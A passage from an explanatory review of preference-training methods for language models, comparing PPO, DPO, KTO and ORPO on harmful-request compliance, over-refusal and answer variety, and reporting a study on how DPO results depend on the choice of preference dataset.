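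| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

On familiar prompts, the four trained models were within seven points of each other. On DataAdvisor, ORPO and KTO answered more than a third of the harmful requests, while DPO and PPO answered almost none. DPO wrongly refused at most 2.2% of harmless prompts, so it wasn't refusing everything. The two unfamiliar sets have 700 and 1,000 prompts, so sampling error is at most about four points either way.

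The gap between SFT and the other methods reflects the added safety data as well as the training method. DPO, KTO and ORPO shared that data, so their differences must come from the losses or the settings. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO's SFT term explains its different result, but ORPO's learning rate was also eight times DPO's. The paper reports one result per method rather than an average over seeds. The experiment shows that safety can vary widely between models trained on the same examples, but it doesn't establish a general ranking of the losses.

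The team also measured how varied 16 answers to each prompt were, using the similarity of their sentence embeddings. Every preference method except ORPO made the answers less varied than SFT did. In Hong and colleagues' Phi-2 experiment, ORPO's answers had been less varied than DPO's. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, increased variety under every method. Developers can therefore recover some variety without changing the loss function.

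DPO's answers also tended to be long, which lowered its score for conciseness but helped it offer constructive alternatives when it refused a harmful request. PPO best balanced conciseness with offering alternatives.

### The same loss on different data

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, kept the loss fixed and changed the preference pairs. They trained eight models with length-normalised DPO on five public datasets and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. They also built a sixth dataset, UltraMix, from the best parts of the other five. These are the averages for two models that had gone through the same SFT stage:

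| Preference data | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix (named after the loss) | 44,000 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The starting model mattered most here too. The eight models' averages ranged from 33.3 to 56.6 before preference training. Training on the Tülu 3 pairs added between 1.3 and 4.3 points, and UltraMix did better than Tülu 3 on every model.

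Dataset size accounts for some of the differences between datasets. For these two models, each run made one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, which gives about 2,100 updates on the Tülu 3 data and about 80 on HelpSteer2. Dataset size can't explain UltraMix's lead, because UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset.

An average also hides how each dataset affects individual skills. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on a set of science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%. For a developer who cares about one skill, the choice of dataset can therefore matter far more than the averages suggest.

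The team used a reward model to check the labels. In every dataset except the coding one, it scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. Removing such pairs raised the average score in all ten combinations of these two models and the five datasets, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But Llama trained on a mixture selected only by agreement with the reward model scored 51.7, lower than with the full Tülu 3 data. UltraMix also selects for well-written prompts and a balance of tasks.

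Because every run used DPO, the study can't show whether the data matter more than the loss. The two also aren't fully separate, since a developer with a good reward model can use it to improve either one. Filtering discards a pair when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, while reward model distillation in effect reverses the pair's label.
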